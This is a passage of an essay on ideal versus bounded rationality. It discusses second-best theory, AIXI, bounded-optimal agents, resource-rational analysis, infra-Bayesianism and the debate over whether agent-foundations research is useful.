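Economists have a more general reason to distrust ideals. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that when an economy's best outcome requires several conditions and one cannot be met, meeting the others may make the outcome worse. For example, competition is normally one of these conditions. But if a monopoly pollutes a river and nobody can stop the pollution, breaking up the monopoly could increase output and pollute the river more.

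AIXI with a dogmatic prior has the same problem. Planning ahead is part of the ideal, but with this prior it keeps the agent in the trap, which an agent that cares only about the next reward escapes.

Beliefs can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the evidence gives rain a probability of 0.8. Ideal beliefs fit the evidence and are also *coherent*, meaning here that the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1. A forecaster correctly gives "no rain" a probability of 0.2 but can't stop giving rain 0.5. In the table, error is the squared distance of each figure from the truth, which is 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't.

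| Rain, no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2 (the starting point) | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.65, 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 | 0.365 |
| 0.8, 0.2 (the ideal) | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 |

The forecaster could become coherent by raising the second figure to 0.5. That would meet one more condition of the ideal, but it would increase the average error from 0.41 to 0.50, because the second figure was the only one that fitted the evidence.

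Julia Staffel defends a more hopeful view in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). She argues that a person can come closer to an ideal without meeting its conditions one by one. On a suitable measure of distance, a person who moves straight towards the nearest coherent beliefs becomes more accurate whatever happens. In the example, adding 0.15 to each figure gives 0.65 and 0.35 and reduces the error by 0.045 whether or not it rains. Moving only halfway also reduces the error. The forecaster doesn't need to know what the evidence supports, since the two starting figures determine the direction.

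This is a good answer for anyone who can take the direct route. A forecaster who really cannot change the 0.5 can't take it, and a limited agent may be unable to find it. The calculation is trivial with two figures, but for thousands of logically connected beliefs, even checking whether they are coherent is NP-hard. Staffel's result is also only about beliefs, whereas the dogmatic prior shows that planning better can harm an agent.

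In *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022), Jennifer Carr defends studying ideal rationality without recommending that people imitate it. When we judge what someone ought to believe, we take some of their limits as given and set others aside. If we take their memory and available time as given, we get a standard they can meet, whereas setting these limits aside gives a stricter standard that concerns only how well beliefs fit the evidence. We use the two standards to answer different questions, so the fact that nobody can meet the stricter one doesn't refute it.

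Carr's defence suits the use of AIXI as a bound. In the L/R game, we needed to know the best possible score to work out how much of an agent's shortfall was due to poor play. But such a standard doesn't identify what the agent should change, and Lipsey and Lancaster's argument shows why we can't simply infer this from what the ideal agent does.

### Starting from the limits

Some researchers avoid the gap between ideal and real agents by including the limits in the problem. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian set out the clearest version in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They ask which program is best for a given machine M in a given environment E:

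$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E)$$

L_M is the set of programs that M can run, and V is the expected value of what happens when M runs program l in E. AIXI chooses the best *action* and ignores how long the choice takes. Here the choice is among programs, so a program that takes too long to choose its actions scores badly.

Suppose a machine can sort parcels by a quick method, which takes one second and is right 80 per cent of the time, or a careful method, which takes four seconds and is right 95 per cent of the time. Half the parcels must be sorted within two seconds and the other half within six, but the machine can't tell which are which. The quick method alone sorts 80 per cent correctly. The careful method alone misses every short deadline, so it sorts only 47.5 per cent correctly. The best program runs the quick method first, then the careful one, and uses the latest answer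 it has at the deadline, which gives 87.5 per cent. No theory of unlimited agents would recommend the quick guess, because an agent that gets the careful answer at once has no use for it.

On a machine twice as fast, the careful method always meets the deadline, so the best program runs only that method. The best program therefore depends on the machine and the mix of deadlines. Cole Wyeth complains that the best program for one computer may not even run on another. Finding the best program can also be far harder than running it.

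Russell and Subramanian recover some generality with a looser standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well in all sufficiently complex environments as the best program does on the original machine. Computer scientists also ignore fixed factors when they compare algorithms. The result matters in practice only if the factor is modest, unlike the 2^l in AIXItl's running time.

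The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea to people in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). In their method, a researcher states the problem a mind has to solve, lists the mental operations available and the effort each takes, and works out which way of using them best balances success against effort. If people behave differently, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

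One example is anchoring, the tendency to start from some number and end up with an estimate too close to it. Suppose a person starts 16 units from the right answer, and each adjustment halves the distance. The person loses one point for every unit of error and three for every adjustment. The first adjustment saves eight points of error and the second saves four, but a third would save only two, so it is best to stop four units short. If the penalty for an adjustment is 1.5 points, it is best to make a third and stop two units short. If there is no penalty, there is no reason to stop short. In experiments by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, people's estimates stayed closer to the starting number when the penalty for taking time was higher.

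An analysis that penalises computation can explain as sensible some behaviour that an unlimited theory could only classify as an error. But a researcher who is free to choose the penalties can make almost any behaviour look optimal, so predictions about how behaviour shifts when the penalties change are better evidence. Measuring the error also requires knowing the right answer, which often comes from an unlimited theory such as Bayesian inference.

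Vanessa Kosoy tries to keep more generality in her learning-theoretic agenda, which dates from 2018. She looks for guarantees that efficient algorithms can satisfy across a class of environments. A typical guarantee limits an agent's *regret*, which is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for the environment it is in. For example, if the regret after T cycles is at most √T, an agent loses at most 10 over 100 cycles and at most 100 over 10,000, so the limit on its average loss per cycle falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Such a bound limits how slowly the agent can learn, which asymptotic optimality does not. In environments with irreversible mistakes, such as Hutter's two doors, no agent can have a bound of this kind without further help.

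An agent smaller than its world also can't hold a complete hypothesis about it. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Suppose every second bit of a sequence is 0, and the others follow a rule too complex for the agent. The agent can adopt the hypothesis "every second bit is 0", assume nothing about the other bits, and choose the action whose worst-case result is best. Wyeth is not sure that this much pessimism is justified. The agenda replaces the single equation that made AIXI attractive with a collection of guarantees, each for its own class of environments.

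### Does intelligence have a simple theory?

Both programmes assume there is something general to discover. The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned this assumption, which he called "realism about rationality", in a September 2018 essay. He noted that physicists can define momentum with an exact equation, but biologists can't do the same for evolutionary fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings. Realists, in Ngo's sense, think intelligence is more like momentum. He was inclined to doubt it because brains and neural networks are both messy.

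Ngo did not accept AIXI as a counterexample. He excluded brute-force approaches for the same reason that he wouldn't call physics a simple theory of biology, even though living things follow the laws of physics.

*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, notes that people disagree even about what the disagreement is. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied that he expected rationality to be about as exact as fitness is in biology, and that this was enough. Biologists can't write down an organism's fitness function, but the theory of evolution still explains why animals are as they are, and an equally good theory of agents would be well worth having.

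Another participant objected that an inexact theory supports only conclusions that follow from it in a few steps. One can infer in a single short step from the theory of evolution that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. A search engine, however, depends on many layers of design, and engineers could build it only because the bottom layers, such as logic gates, work almost perfectly. If machine learning lies between a theory of rationality and a finished AI system, the theory may be too inexact to support conclusions about that system. Others pointed out that people have built successfully on very inexact theories. Management advice seems to make companies more productive, and the founders of the United States worked from a theory of liberty that was far from complete.

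Kosoy compared the theory of intelligence to complexity theory. This comparison seems to give a better idea of the theory's likely usefulness than comparisons to momentum or fitness. A programmer who knows that a problem is NP-hard knows what not to hope for, even without knowing the best way to solve it. The bounds in the theory of ideal agents help in the same way.

Ngo later restated his doubt more precisely. He thought some concepts make sense in ordinary cases but not at the extreme. One animal can be fitter than another, but it is hard to say whether a perfectly fit animal would live forever or have infinitely many young. If intelligence is like this, studying its limit is a mistake even if there is a good theory of intelligence itself. In Norton's terms, the balls would keep getting larger, but there would be no infinite ball.

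AIXI partly answers this version of the doubt. The limit exists, since AIXI reaches the maximum of Υ, but it depends on the choice of reference machine. So there are many well-defined ideals, which is more than Ngo's argument allows, though a realist would want a single ideal.

In a comment on a 2025 post, Ngo wrote that he now holds a view very close to the realism he had criticised. His change of mind shows that the question is unsettled, but it is hardly evidence about intelligence.

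### Three tests of a useful theory

A theory can be true and elegant without being useful. Wyeth, who works on AIXI, compares it with Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. He finds them less elegant and much more limited than AIXI, but thinks they have probably been far more useful, because many tasks fit their assumptions and those assumptions allow practical algorithms.

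Wyeth suggests judging a theory of intelligence by three criteria. First, its definitions should be robust, so that arbitrary choices don't affect the results. Turing machines are robust in this sense, since changing the number of tapes or symbols leaves the set of computable functions the same. Second, anything the theory leaves unspecified should be learnable from experience. Third, the theory should have a continuous version, in which small changes to an agent cause small changes in its performance. Engineers train neural networks by making many small improvements, but changing one character of an ordinary program may stop it from running. Wyeth expects this third criterion to be the most controversial.

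| | Solomonoff induction | AIXI | Orseau and Ring's embedded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust definitions | Yes | Not if the reference machine is bad enough | Probably not |
| Learnable from experience | Yes | Only in restricted classes of environments | Probably not |
| Continuous version | Neural networks that predict text | In part | None known |

The entries are Wyeth's judgements. He suspects that giving AIXI a long record of past interactions would reduce its weakness on the first two tests, because it would not have to discover everything by exploring. The fully embedded agent is the most realistic of the three and does worst, so removing an idealisation can make a theory less useful.

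These tests don't replace observation. *Agent foundations* (Alex_Altair, 2025) defends research on the nature of agents that for now involves no experiments, and compares it to early computer science, when people worked out what computers could do before building them. One commenter answers that for every mathematical theory that captures something real, there are a million similar ones that don't, and that only experiments can tell them apart. Another lists ideas that came largely from thought alone, including Turing machines and Landauer's limit. The first commenter replies that most theories of this kind became reliable only after scientists had tested and corrected them. Altair accepts that a finished theory must make testable predictions, but says that after more than three years the work hasn't reached that stage.

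The theory of universal induction has at least begun to make predictions. In the same discussion, Wyeth says he expected language models to predict data from the universal prior reasonably well without special training, and they apparently do. He also cites work by Peter Bloem in which a network became better at predicting text after first being trained on such data. Wyeth calls the connection very loose, but this is still the right sort of evidence because it bears on whether real predictors behave at all like the ideal one.

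### Whether the effort belongs elsewhere

Many of the people in this debate want to prevent disasters caused by advanced AI, and for them every year spent on theory is a year taken from other work toward that goal. The commenter who asks for experiments also asks why anyone worried about that danger should fund research that may have no bearing on it. *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* ranks regulation that would stop the release of superintelligence far above all technical safety research, whether practical or theoretical, at least until there are strong guarantees of safety. But it accepts that theory is a reasonable choice for researchers, because practical techniques may do more harm than good without such regulation.

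The objection is weak against someone who studies ideal agents to understand intelligence, because it would count equally against most of mathematics and philosophy. It is also unclear how much stopping would achieve, since Wyeth describes academic work on AIXI as sparse, and a mathematician who gave it up would not necessarily be good at drafting laws. A strong guarantee of safety would require someone to work out exactly what it guaranteed.

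The objection is much stronger against someone who defends the work as urgent. That person should be able to say which result is needed and why it is likely to arrive in time. A theory that needs another twenty years cannot help with a danger five years away. Wyeth advises his colleagues to keep asking whether their theory can be made useful, particularly if they think little time is left. He suggests that mathematics from five years ago should usually have led to a machine learning paper by now. AIXI took about twice that long to get from its definition around 2000 to the first approximation that could learn Pacman.
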